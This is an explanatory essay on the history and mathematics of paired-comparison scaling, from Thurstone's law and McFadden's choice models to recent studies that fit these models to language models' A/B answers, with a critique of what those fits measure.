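# Thurstone's law of comparative judgment and discrete choice experiments as precedents for measuring the preferences of language models

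## How choices between pairs came to be used as measurements

In a paired comparison, a researcher offers a respondent two options and asks which one they prefer, or which has more of some quality. Psychologists first used this method to measure sensations such as heaviness and brightness, and from the 1920s to measure opinions and values. Economists adapted the same mathematics in the 1960s and 1970s to forecast how people would travel to work. Since 2025, AI researchers have used paired comparisons with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out whether the models' answers follow a consistent set of values.

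The method infers how much people value things from the choices they make, because values cannot be observed directly. A single choice carries little information about strength of preference, but repeated choices carry more. Someone who picks tea over coffee on nine mornings out of ten seems to favour tea more than someone who picks it on six. To turn those frequencies into measurements of preference, a researcher needs a theory of why the same person does not choose the same drink every morning.

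### From lifted weights to train passengers

Ernst Weber, a German physiologist, found in the 1830s that people notice a difference between two weights only when it reaches a roughly constant fraction of the lighter one. Someone who can just tell 102 grams from 100 needs about 204 to notice a difference from 200. In 1860 Gustav Fechner used this just-noticeable difference as a unit for measuring sensation. He treated every such step as an equal increase in felt heaviness, however many grams it took, and this gave him a scale of felt heaviness.

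In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure stimuli without a physical unit such as grams, so it works for the excellence of handwriting as well as for weights. He pointed out that a just-noticeable difference exists only because observers are inconsistent, giving different answers when they compare the same two weights on different occasions. Thurstone concluded that the impression a stimulus makes fluctuates from one occasion to the next. He called the size of this fluctuation the discriminal dispersion and used it as his unit of measurement. The more often the order of two stimuli's impressions reverses, the closer together the stimuli lie on the scale. Thurstone did not allow "equal" as an answer, a format now called forced choice in surveys.

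The idea grew out of Thurstone's teaching. He recalled in *The Measurement of Value* that it was more interesting to ask students which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, or which of two offences was more serious, than which of two weights was heavier. He tabulated the proportion of students who preferred each option to each of the others. His test of a theory was that, if he erased some of the proportions, the right theory should let him reconstruct them. The main evidence for values in language models comes from the same kind of test.

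In 1931 Thurstone applied the method to economics by asking one subject to choose between imaginary bundles of goods. He found the results encouraging, but most economists did not. W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman, among others, complained in 1942 that the choices were hypothetical.

Work on the mathematics went on. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula that is easier to compute than Thurstone's. Each option has a score, and the probability that A beats B is

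P(A over B) = exp(score of A) / [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)].

The gap between two scores is then the natural logarithm of the odds. Choosing tea on nine mornings out of ten gives odds of 9 to 1 and a gap of 2.2. Choosing it on six out of ten gives odds of 1.5 to 1 and a gap of 0.4. By this measure, the first tea drinker's preference is more than five times as strong as the second's.

In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula by assuming that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. This assumption is known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Jacob Marschak brought Thurstone's and Luce's results into economics in 1960. *Probabilising the consumer* traces how he and other economists tried during the 1950s to describe consumers by probabilities of choice. In 1964 Luce and the statistician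 John Tukey introduced conjoint measurement. They proved that, under certain conditions, a ranking of combinations, such as flats with different prices and distances from work, is enough to construct a separate numerical scale for each attribute.

Daniel McFadden turned this work into a forecasting tool. His 1976 survey of the field, *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces his approach to Luce and Marschak and to a problem about the choice of highway routes, for which he wrote his first computer program in 1965. He described each option by attributes, such as cost and waiting time, and estimated from people's choices how much weight each attribute carried. These weights can be used to forecast how many people would choose an option that does not exist yet. McFadden's team surveyed travellers before San Francisco's BART railway opened. In Access Magazine in 2002, he reported that the team had forecast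 that BART would carry 6.3 percent of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15 percent. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. An accurate total does not guarantee that the weights behind it are accurate, however, and McFadden added that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, since it overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus.

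McFadden also credited later surveys of hypothetical choices with better forecasts for new products. Economists call the answers to such surveys stated preferences, as opposed to the preferences people reveal in markets. The discrete choice experiment is one such survey, in which a researcher describes imaginary options, varies their attributes by design, and asks respondents to choose.

### One formula and two kinds of scale

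A single idea connects Thurstone to McFadden. Each option has a fixed value V and a random term e, and the respondent picks the option with the higher total:

P(A over B) = P( V(A) + e(A) > V(B) + e(B) ).

The general random utility model gives each option a fixed value V plus a random term. The respondent picks A whenever the random advantage of B is smaller than the fixed advantage of A, so the fixed values affect the choice only through their difference, V(A) − V(B). The formula for the choice probabilities depends on the distribution the researcher assumes for the random terms. The bell curve gives Thurstone's model. The Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on one side, gives the formula of Bradley, Terry and Luce for two options and McFadden's multinomial logit for more than two.

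The formula does not specify where the noise comes from. Thurstone had in mind one person whose impressions fluctuate. An economist may prefer to think of many people, each with fixed tastes, who differ from one another. McFadden showed that the two interpretations are formally equivalent, so a researcher who sees only the proportions cannot tell which one is correct.

Values can be placed on an ordinal or a cardinal scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a marathon, so any other numbers in the same order would work as well. A cardinal scale also gives distances. The zero and the size of a degree on the Celsius scale are conventions, but the gap between 10 and 30 degrees is twice the gap between 10 and 20, and it is still twice as large when the temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit.

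Perfectly consistent choices yield only an ordinal scale. If people choose tea over coffee every time and coffee over water every time, the ranking is clear but the distances between the drinks are unknown. Inconsistent choices reveal those distances, because a pair whose order sometimes reverses must lie closer together than a pair whose order never does. The cardinal scale therefore depends on what is assumed about the noise in the choices. If that assumption is wrong, the distances will be wrong too, though the ranking may well still be correct.

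### How a language model comes to answer "A" or "B"

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The program divides each logit by a setting called the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. It then uses a fixed rule to turn the results into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them.

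Suppose a prompt offers two options, and the logit of "A" is one point higher than that of "B". Ignoring all other tokens, the model answers "A" 73 percent of the time at temperature 1, 88 percent at temperature 0.5 and 62 percent at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the share of "A" answers approaches 100 percent, and the frequencies show only which logit is higher.

Drawing a token in this way matches McFadden's model exactly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, proved that it is mathematically equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to each logit score, with temperature as the size of the noise, and taking the highest total. They also noted that anyone with access to a model's internals can read the logit scores directly, an advantage over human subjects, whose V an economist has to infer from their choices.

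The proof concerns tokens and holds for any logit scores, including those of a model with no stable preferences, so it is not evidence that a model has such preferences. The score of "A" depends on the entire prompt, including what option A is, its position, the wording of the question and what appears next to the option. Whether an outcome keeps the same value from one prompt to the next is an empirical question, and Buchanan and Foster treat it as one.

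### The procedure that researchers now apply to language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues ran such an experiment on a large scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and one of an asteroid impact. They showed each of 23 models two descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and told it to respond with only "A" or "B".

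For each pair they took ten draws with the outcomes in one order and ten with the order reversed, by default at temperature 1. The share of the twenty answers that favour an outcome is its estimated probability of winning. They then fitted Thurstone's model, which gives every outcome x a bell curve with a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x):

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ).

Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If two outcomes both have a spread of 1 and their means are 1 apart, the formula gives the one with the higher mean a 76 percent chance of being chosen. A computer adjusts the 1,000 parameters, a mean and a spread for each outcome, until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones.

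Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 of them, roughly 7 percent, and chose them in stages. They first fitted the model to a random set of pairs, then concentrated on pairs whose fitted means were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, refitting after every batch. Close pairs are more useful because when an outcome wins all twenty draws, it is clearly better, but there is no way to tell from the result whether the gap is large or enormous.

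Each pair is presented in both orders because models can favor one letter when the choice is close. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered "A" when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, whichever came first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, leaned towards "B" in close cases. If a model always picks the same letter, pooling the two orders gives a 50–50 split between the options.

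Mazeika and colleagues interpret the habit of choosing the same letter in both orders as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt forbids a neutral answer, and they found that pooling the two orders improved the fit for a wide range of models. But the habit could also come from a model that slightly prefers the car and has a stronger bias towards the letter "A". In that case, pooling cancels the bias but also hides the preference. Changing the sum of money would produce the same switches under either explanation.

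To check the fit, Mazeika and colleagues set aside randomly chosen pairs and measured how often the outcome with the higher fitted value was also the one the model chose more often, the same kind of check as with Thurstone's erased table. They also computed average confidence, which is the share of the twenty answers that went to the more popular outcome, averaged over pairs. For comparison, they ran the procedure on an imaginary respondent that answers at random.

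| | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 90.3% |
| Random answers | 50.3% | 58.7% |

The random respondent's confidence is above 50 percent because twenty tosses of a fair coin seldom split evenly, and the more frequent side gets about 59 percent on average. Models with better scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, also tended to have higher accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

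The figures rule out random answers, but a respondent that always chose the longer sentence would score almost perfectly, because any rule that sorts the outcomes along a single line will pass the test. The held-out pairs are new combinations of outcomes already included in the fit, so the test does not cover new outcomes. It also scores only which outcome is chosen, which is ordinal information. An accuracy of 92 percent is therefore good evidence for a ranking but little evidence of the distances between outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues themselves describe utilities as unique up to any transformation that preserves order, yet they calculate rates of exchange between lives in different countries, which require those distances. The zero point is also a convention. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which repeats the fit in different deployment contexts, had to fix the outcome "no change" at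 zero before comparing contexts.

Other papers have adopted the procedure nonetheless. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies it to all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios about education. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports 28 separate fits, all with held-out accuracy above 85 percent. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses the probabilities of the answer tokens directly instead of sampling answers, and gives every option the same spread, as in Thurstone's simplest case.

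A good fit, then, is easy to get, but it is harder to know what it measures. Thurstone knew whose judgments he was collecting, but it is less clear who the respondent is when one program answers the same prompt twenty times. The noise also may not be the kind the formula assumes. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) put every pair to seven models in both orders and found inconsistencies that random noise around a single ranking does not explain. Other questions are whether the values stay the same when someone rewords the question or adds a third option, and whether more of a good thing raises its value. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) strengthened and weakened outcomes from Mazeika's list by degrees, and even the most capable models they tested often failed to respond consistently. Finally,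 as economists objected to Thurstone's imaginary bundles, the respondent might choose differently if the choice had consequences.

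## How Thurstone's law turns choice proportions into distances

The formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models is a special case of an equation Thurstone published in 1927. Deriving it takes a few steps, but nearly every step adds an assumption that may not hold for a given respondent.

### From fluctuating impressions to a distance

Suppose one person compares two handwriting samples several hundred times and says each time which is better. In each comparison, the person forms an impression of how good each sample is. Thurstone treated these impressions as random quantities that follow a bell curve for each sample. The centre of sample 1's curve is its scale value, S1, and the curve's standard deviation is its discriminal dispersion, σ1. Sample 2 has its own S2 and σ2.

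The person prefers sample 1 whenever its impression is the higher of the two at that moment, which means whenever the difference between the impressions is positive. This difference also follows a bell curve. Its centre is S1 − S2 and its variance is

σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2,

where r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. A positive correlation makes the difference steadier. A reader in a generous mood, for example, overrates both samples, and their order stays the same.

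The share of judgments in favour of sample 1 equals the part of this curve that lies above zero. A table of the normal curve converts the share into a number of standard deviations, the normal deviate x12. It is 0 for a share of 50 percent, about 0.5 for 69 percent, 1 for 84 percent and 2 for 98 percent. Multiplying it by the standard deviation of the difference gives the law of comparative judgment:

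S1 − S2 = x12 · √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2).

The observed proportion determines only x12. If 84 percent of judgments favour sample 1, the uncorrelated samples lie about 1.4 units apart when both dispersions are 1, but about 3.1 units apart when one dispersion is 3 and the other is 1. To calculate a distance from a single pair, the researcher therefore has to assume something about the noise or estimate it from other pairs.

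### The five cases

In its full form, the law has more unknowns than equations. Comparing more pairs doesn't help, because each new proportion adds one equation but also one unknown, the correlation for that pair. Thurstone set out five versions, or cases, most of which simplify the arithmetic by making stronger assumptions.

| | Who judges | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Case I | One observer, many times per pair | r is the same for every pair |
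| Case II | Many observers, once per pair | As in Case I, and impressions follow a bell curve across the group |
| Case III | One or many | r is zero |
| Case IV | One or many | r is zero and the dispersions differ only moderately |
| Case V | One or many | r is zero and all dispersions are equal |

The move from one observer to many is the boldest of these steps. Thurstone argued that for a single observer, the bell curve is true by definition. A psychological scale does not exist until someone constructs it, so he could define it as the spacing that makes the observer's impressions normally distributed. But the spread of opinions across a group is a fact about the people in it, and it could be lopsided or have two humps. Thurstone thought it safe enough for practical purposes to assume a normal distribution unless prejudice split the group "in some curious way".

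Thurstone's law can hide disagreement within a group. If half the group always ranks A above B and the other half always ranks B above A, the proportion is 50 percent and the law places A and B at the same point. It would also place them there if everyone were indifferent and tossed a coin.

With many observers, the dispersion also measures how far people disagree. For example, in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932), Thurstone analysed the answers of 250 Chicago high-school pupils who had been shown all 78 pairs of thirteen nationalities and ethnic groups and had said which group in each pair they would rather associate with. With equal dispersions (Case V), the predicted proportions differed from the observed ones by 3.6 percentage points on average. With a separate dispersion for each group (Case III), the average difference fell to 2.5 points. Case V fitted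 worst for Jews, who had the widest dispersion under Case III. Thurstone took this to mean that the pupils' attitudes towards Jews varied more than their attitudes towards any other group.

Some of that improvement was to be expected, since Case III has twelve more numbers to adjust. Thurstone also checked more directly whether the dispersions were equal. He plotted the normal deviates from comparing one option with all the others against the corresponding deviates for a second option. If the two options have equal dispersions, the points should scatter around a line with a slope of 1, but the slopes he found differed from 1.

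Setting r to zero assumes that the impression one option makes has no influence on the impression of its neighbour. Thurstone knew of two reasons to doubt this. A judge's mood can shift both impressions in the same direction, while contrast pushes them apart, because a very fine sample makes the one beside it look worse. He expected both effects to be small for things as complex as handwriting. Mosteller's *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1951) later showed that Case V still holds if every pair has the same correlation, even when it isn't zero. The correlation then changes only the size of the unit.

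Mazeika and colleagues have the data of Thurstone's Case I, in which one respondent answers many times, and use the assumptions of Case III, in which impressions are independent and each outcome has its own spread. Independence may not hold here, because a language model processes both options in one prompt, and the description of one may well affect how it responds to the other.

### A prediction that can fail

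Case V is the easiest to work by hand. If the common dispersion is the unit, the law simplifies to S1 − S2 = 1.41 · x12.

Suppose 69 percent of people prefer A to B and 69 percent prefer B to C. The normal deviate of 69 percent is 0.496, so each distance is 1.41 × 0.496, or about 0.70, and A lies 1.40 above C. Dividing by 1.41 gives a deviate of 0.99, which corresponds to 84 percent in the table of the normal curve. The law therefore predicts that about 84 percent of people prefer A to C, without using any direct comparisons of the two.

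If 1,000 people answer each question and 95 percent of them prefer A to C, Case V is wrong about these options. It is also wrong if 70 percent do, even though the order of A, B and C is still consistent. With the twenty draws per pair that Mazeika and colleagues collected, one such triple would provide little evidence either way, because a true rate of 84 percent regularly produces anywhere from 14 to 20 choices of A.

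A failed prediction doesn't show which assumption was wrong. Suppose A is chosen over C 95 percent of the time and B's dispersion is about 2.1 times that of A and C. All three proportions then fit the law exactly. Impressions of B vary so much that comparisons with it come out closer to even. Case V, which assumes equal dispersions, would therefore place B too near A and C, while Case III allows for the difference.

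The extra freedom makes Case III hard to test with few options. With three options, it has four adjustable numbers and only three proportions to match, so it often fits whatever the proportions are. With four options, there are six of each. The proportions outnumber the adjustable numbers only when there are five or more options, and the data can then properly test the model. Mazeika and colleagues are well past that point, with 998 adjustable numbers and 8,965 pairs.

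The figure of 998 excludes two numbers, the scale's origin and its unit. Both are set by convention, as they are for degrees Celsius. Thurstone gave one stimulus the value zero and used its dispersion as the unit. We can therefore say that A is twice as far from C as B is, but not that A is twice as good as B, because moving the origin would change that ratio.

The choice of unit also affects comparisons between respondents. If one model's outcomes span six units and another's span three, the first model may have stronger preferences, or it may just answer more consistently.

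### Why near-unanimous answers measure so little

Case V converts proportions into distances at a very uneven rate:

| Share preferring A to B | Distance from B to A |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.18 |
| 75% | 0.95 |
| 90% | 1.81 |
| 99% | 3.29 |
| 99.9% | 4.37 |
| 100% | infinite |

Raising a choice proportion from 99 to 99.9 percent adds more distance than raising it from 50 to 75 percent. A few stray answers can therefore move an option far along the scale when its proportions are near 0 or 100 percent. Thurstone derived a weight for each proportion from its sampling error, and his formula gives a proportion of 55 percent about nine times the weight of a proportion of 99 percent.

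Weighting the proportions by hand was laborious, so in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928) Thurstone discarded every proportion above .97 or below .03 and weighted the rest equally. He measured only the gaps between neighbours in the ranking and added them up, because he found that two options far apart on the scale produce too many proportions of 0 and 100 percent for satisfactory scaling.

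Discarding lopsided answers also biases the estimates, because those answers are evidence that two options lie far apart. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, simulated 1,000 experiments with six options whose true positions they had chosen. When they kept the unanimous pairs, the estimated distances were too large on average, because a unanimous result sets a minimum distance but no maximum. When they removed those pairs, the distances were too small. They therefore added a prior, an assumption built into the fit that very large distances are unlikely. The prior reduced the bias in the simulations, but it also partly determines the estimated distance between options on which everyone agrees.

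Thurstone's original law did not provide error bars. *Louis Leon Thurstone in Monte Carlo* derives them for Case V from simulated experiments, as a function of the number of options and the number of observations. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk obtain theirs by repeatedly resampling the respondents and refitting the scale. They found that uncertainty grows with distance from the reference option because errors accumulate along the chain of comparisons.

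This matters more for language models than it did for Thurstone's students, because the models' answers are often very one-sided. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* reports a measure of decisiveness that is 0 when every pair splits evenly and 100 when every choice is certain. Over 500 items, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored 84.8 and Qwen3-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba, scored 65.3. The fitted probability of the favoured item therefore averaged about 92 percent for Llama and 83 percent for Qwen. Since some pairs are close, many others must be well above those averages.

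If a model picks the same outcome in all twenty draws, its true rate of choosing that outcome could be as low as 86 percent, since that rate still produces such a run about one time in twenty. Under Case V, the distance could therefore be 1.5 or any larger number. *How AI Systems Think About Education* uses ten draws per pair, and ten identical answers are compatible with a true rate as low as 74 percent.

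Mazeika and colleagues concentrate their questions on pairs that seem close, which serves the same purpose as Thurstone's adding up of distances between neighbours. This works as long as there are enough close pairs to connect the whole scale. If a model puts every catastrophe below every minor nuisance in every draw, the answers set no upper limit on the distance between the two groups, and the reported distance depends on where the fitting program stops. Their procedure also has an optional last step that fills in answers for unasked pairs wherever the fitted scale makes the answer seem nearly certain, then refits the scale. This step treats guesses about lopsided pairs as observations, although the distances for those pairs are the least certain.

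Researchers who can read the probabilities of the answer tokens directly avoid sampling error and can distinguish 99 percent from 99.9 percent without thousands of draws. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend their own method only where respondents vary in their answers. For wider ranges, they suggest changing the question by using difference scaling, in which respondents see two pairs and say which pair differs more.

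Some uses don't require distances. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* compares outcomes from the top third of a model's ranking with outcomes from the bottom third. An error in the distances would hardly affect that comparison, but it would directly affect a rate of exchange between two outcomes.

### The dispute over the normal curve

S. S. Stevens, a psychologist known for classifying measurement scales, distrusted Thurstone's method and called it "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales" (quoted in Adams and Messick, 1957, *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*). A researcher starts with an order, assumes that some quantity follows a bell curve, and stretches the scale until it does. The units then look equal only because the researcher assumed the curve. Luce, whose own model rests on a different assumption, also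 complained that Thurstone's assumptions were ad hoc.

Adams and Messick replied that the assumption can be tested. Stretching a scale can make any one distribution normal, but it usually can't make several distributions on the same scale normal at once.

They proved this for a related method of Thurstone's, in which people sort items into ordered categories. For example, readers might repeatedly sort essays into four piles from worst to best. For essay A, 16 percent of the placements are in the lowest pile, 50 percent in the lowest two and 84 percent in the lowest three. The normal deviates of these shares are −1, 0 and 1, so A's curve is normal if the boundaries between piles are evenly spaced. For essay B, the shares are 31, 69 and 93 percent, with deviates of about −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Each is half a unit higher than A's, so with the same boundaries, B fits a normal curve of the same width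 centred half a unit lower.

If B's middle share were 50 percent instead of 69, its deviates would be −0.5, 0 and 1.5, which would no longer form a straight line when plotted against A's. No spacing of the boundaries would make both curves normal, so the model would be false for these essays.

The reply is less complete for paired comparisons. Adams and Messick showed that a finite calculation can in principle decide whether a table of proportions fits the law, but they found no equally simple condition to check. They did show that the law rules out some orderly choices, by constructing hypothetical proportions that rise smoothly with the distance between options but fit no collection of bell curves, whatever their dispersions.

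A further answer to Stevens is that part of the scale does not need the bell curve. A weaker model assumes only that the share choosing the better option rises with the distance between the two options, by the same rule for every pair. If 69 percent prefer A to B and 69 percent prefer B to C, then B lies halfway between A and C, whatever the exact shape of the rule. Adams and Messick found that, given a rich enough set of options, this model yields the same scale as Case V wherever both fit. Unequal dispersions would invalidate this model, because equal proportions would no longer mean equal distances.

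The bell curve matters only when the proportions differ, and even then its exact shape makes little difference in the middle of the range. In the worked example, the logistic curve of Bradley and Terry predicts that 83 percent prefer A to C, and Thurstone's law predicts 84. Telling the two apart would take roughly 10,000 answers. In a later part of his *Remarks*, Mosteller accordingly described normality as "more in the nature of a computational device than anything else".

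Stevens's objection is much stronger when choices are nearly unanimous. With the bell curve, a pair that splits 99.99 to 0.01 is 5.5 times as far apart as a pair that splits 75 to 25. With the logistic curve, it is 8.4 times as far apart. Thurstone could avoid the issue by discarding such lopsided pairs, but a researcher who wants to compare a kayak with an asteroid impact has to keep them. The distance will then depend heavily on the choice of curve, and few studies have enough data to check the curve's tails.

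### Tests of fit and what they leave open

Mosteller devised a formal test of Case V. The question is whether distances add up, so that the distance from option 1 to option 3 equals the distance from 1 to 2 plus the distance from 2 to 3. Fit the scale, calculate the proportion it implies for every pair, and compare this with the observed proportion. Mosteller converted both to angles, θ = arcsin √p, because the sampling error of such an angle is nearly the same for every proportion. With angles in degrees and n judgments per pair, the test statistic is

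χ² = Σ (fitted θ − observed θ)² / (821/n).

If the model is true, chance alone produces an average total of (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 for k options. A much larger total is evidence against the model.

Mosteller's example was the 1948 American League baseball season, with the eight clubs as the options and 22 games between each pair. The test statistic was 14.8, against an average of 21 from chance alone, so the results fitted a single scale well. Other baseball data usually fitted more closely than chance variation would predict, and Mosteller relayed a possible explanation. If a club wins 25 percent of its games against a rival at home and 75 percent away, its overall share is 50 percent, but that share varies less from season to season than the share of heads in the same number of fair coin tosses.

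The order of the options in a prompt could have the same effect on tests of language models. A model that favours the letter "A" is like a club with a home advantage, and pooling the two orders reduces the variation in its totals. In the extreme case, a model always answers "A", so every pair splits evenly, and a test that is based on the variation of coin tosses could pass a scale that does not fit. Analysing the two orders separately would avoid the problem.

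Small samples also make the test weak. Mosteller considered a case with three options close together and 48 judgments per pair. If the true share for one pair was 12.5 percentage points away from what the scale implied, the test would reject the model only 16 percent of the time. With 20 judgments per pair, it would do so about 10 percent of the time. The test is far more powerful on large tables with thousands of pairs, because small misfits add up in the total. Mosteller added that the test is good at detecting options that do not lie along a single dimension, but unreliable at detecting unequal dispersions and very poor at detecting departures from normality.

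Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, extend the idea to any model in which the choice probability is a fixed function of the difference between two values. They use half of the answers to fit the values and the other half to estimate how far the true proportions lie from the fitted ones. They then compare this estimate with those from data simulated under the model. They prove that the smallest misfit such a test can reliably detect shrinks with more options and more comparisons per pair.

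They applied the test to a leaderboard on which people compare the responses of two chatbots, so the language models here are the options being judged. With small sets of chatbots, about 10 percent of random splits of the data exceeded the threshold for rejection, and the model fitted adequately for around nine chatbots. With 21 chatbots, about 60 percent of the splits exceeded the threshold. A single scale can thus describe a few options well but fail when more are added, although the test's greater sensitivity may explain some of the change. The theory also assumes that every probability stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, which is hard to justify for a respondent as decisive as a large language model.

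The accuracy figures in studies of language models are a much weaker test than any of these, because they depend only on the order within each pair. In the worked example, a share of 60, 84 or 99 percent for A over C would count as equally accurate, though only 84 percent agrees with the distances. *How AI Systems Think About Education* nonetheless uses this accuracy as its measure of coherence. Also reporting the average gap between predicted and observed proportions, as Thurstone did, would take little extra work.

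Even the strictest test, like the accuracy check, cannot distinguish a preference from any other rule that places the options along a line. The baseball clubs passed, although their scale values reflect pitching, batting and whatever else wins games rather than preferences. A language model's fitted values might likewise reflect how good the outcomes are, how often people praise them in the training text or how cheerful the descriptions sound. To separate these, a researcher has to vary one while holding the others fixed, for instance by describing the same outcome in gloomier words.

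## Thurstone's scales of nationality preference and the seriousness of crimes

Thurstone had applied his law to weights and handwriting before he applied it to social values in two studies of Chicago students, one on the seriousness of crimes and one on nationality preferences. There is no independent measure of how serious a crime such as perjury is, so he could check his scales only against the answers he had used to build them.

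### Nineteen offences

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone gave 266 students at the University of Chicago a list of 171 pairs of offences and asked them to underline the more serious one in each pair, guessing if necessary. The pairs covered every combination of nineteen offences, including homicide, rape, kidnapping, forgery, libel, bootlegging and vagrancy. Thurstone supplied a sheet of definitions because some students in a trial run had not known all the terms. No more than five students skipped any one pair.

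Rape ranked as the most serious offence and vagrancy as the least. All four sex offences on the list ranked above all the property offences. Thurstone was measuring seriousness as the students judged it, and he accepted that they might be quite wrong by some objective standard.

When the students compared homicide and rape directly, 56 percent called homicide more serious. Rape still came first on the scale because it did better against the other seventeen offences. Thurstone thought the discrepancy might be due to chance, which is plausible. If opinion were evenly divided, 266 students would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in twenty, and he had 171 pairs. An option's place on the scale also depends on the other options, so homicide might have come first in a different set of offences.

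The law predicted that 83 percent of students would rate seduction as more serious than forgery, and 82 percent did. Some predictions were off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and occasionally by 8 or 9. Thurstone considered this fit as close as could be expected with 266 students. The standard error for an evenly divided pair is about 3 points, so a few gaps of 6 or 7 would occur even if the law were exactly true.

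Thurstone was less confident about pooling single judgments from many students instead of using repeated judgments from one person. He called this "a weak point in the argument" and defended it mainly by pointing to the good fit.

### What later repetitions found

Coombs (1967), in *Thurstone's Measurement of Social Values Revisited Forty Years Later*, repeated the study with a comparable group of American students. Trynes (1993) reports in *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons* that the two rankings largely agreed. Rape had dropped from first place to second, behind homicide, and the other sex offences had fallen relative to crimes against property and the person. Trynes reports that a 1977 repetition found that sex offences had fallen further.

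These are changes in relative position. Each scale has its own zero and unit, so if the students of 1966 had considered every offence worse by the same amount, the scale would have looked the same. For the same reason, the results can't show whether students had become more lenient about adultery or stricter about burglary.

Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the original pairs and definitions to 260 college students in the late 1990s. Homicide was again at the top and vagrancy at the bottom. Stone called the similarity to 1927 remarkable, but the two sets of scale values correlated at only .51. Bootlegging's place on the scale had changed the most. The word referred to a much more prominent crime in 1927, when selling alcohol was illegal throughout the United States.

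The repetition most damaging to Thurstone's defence of pooling was Borg's (1988) *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*. Eighty students judged all pairs of ten offences, and their pooled answers fitted Thurstone's model excellently. But when Borg analysed the students individually, 69 percent of the averaged data combined distinct subgroups who sorted the offences into sets and could not compare offences from different sets. For example, someone might readily rank one theft against another and one assault against another, but have no real answer when asked to rank a theft against an assault. Borg concluded that the seriousness scale describes a regularity in the population, which need not hold for any particular member.

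Forced choice makes this hard to notice, because people must underline one of two offences even when they find them incomparable. Borg also objected that respondents often protest against the format. Trynes replied that theory and data determine whether a scaling method is valid, whatever respondents think of it. That fairly answers the complaint that the task is unpleasant, but Borg's own data had an excellent fit and still concealed the subgroups. Mazeika and colleagues also required an answer to every question, so their good fit does not show that a language model can compare all 500 outcomes on a single scale.

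A wide-ranging list can also exaggerate agreement. Trynes describes an American survey in which the average ratings of Black and white residents correlated at .90 across all offences, but only .67 across property offences. Nearly everyone agrees that murder is worse than a minor offence, and with many such contrasts in a list, overall agreement will be high even if people disagree about all the offences in between. A list of outcomes that contains both a kayak and an asteroid impact could have the same problem, so accuracy within a group of similar outcomes would be more informative than accuracy over the whole list.

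Trynes also tested whether the scale responds to what it is meant to measure. In one experiment, 51 people compared mild and severe versions of ten crimes, which differed in the victim's physical or economic harm. The amount of harm systematically changed the crimes' positions on the scale. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the positions would not be expected to change with harm if they reflected only how familiar or unpleasant each crime's name was. Psychologists still build such scales. *Measuring Perceptions of Crime Severity* (Shao and Crano, 2026) used comparisons of nine offences by 227 people.

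### Twenty-one nationalities

Thurstone designed his 1928 nationality study as a severe test of the law. He gave 239 Chicago undergraduates all 210 pairs of twenty-one nationalities and ethnic groups and asked which group in each pair they would rather associate with. As before, he told them to guess if they could not decide. Thurstone later thought, judging by requests for reprints, that the paper was perhaps one of his best received.

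Thurstone deliberately kept the group of students mixed. About 64 percent were Protestant, 15 percent Jewish and 10 percent Catholic, and at least 40 percent of their parents and grandparents had been born abroad. Opinions about a given nationality might well not follow a bell curve in such a group.

"American" came first, and the scale extended nearly six units below it. Under Case V, that distance means that more than 99.99 percent of students would choose the top group over the bottom one. A sample of 239 is too small to establish such a proportion, so the distance comes from adding the twenty gaps between neighbours in the ranking.

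The predicted proportions differed from the observed ones by .030 on average, or 3 percentage points. Even a perfect theory would have some error, because students do not answer identically twice. To get an idea of how much, Thurstone repeated 21 of the pairs in the questionnaire, with every nationality in two of them. He scattered the repeats at random so that students would be unlikely to remember their first answers. The two proportions for a repeated pair differed by .019 on average.

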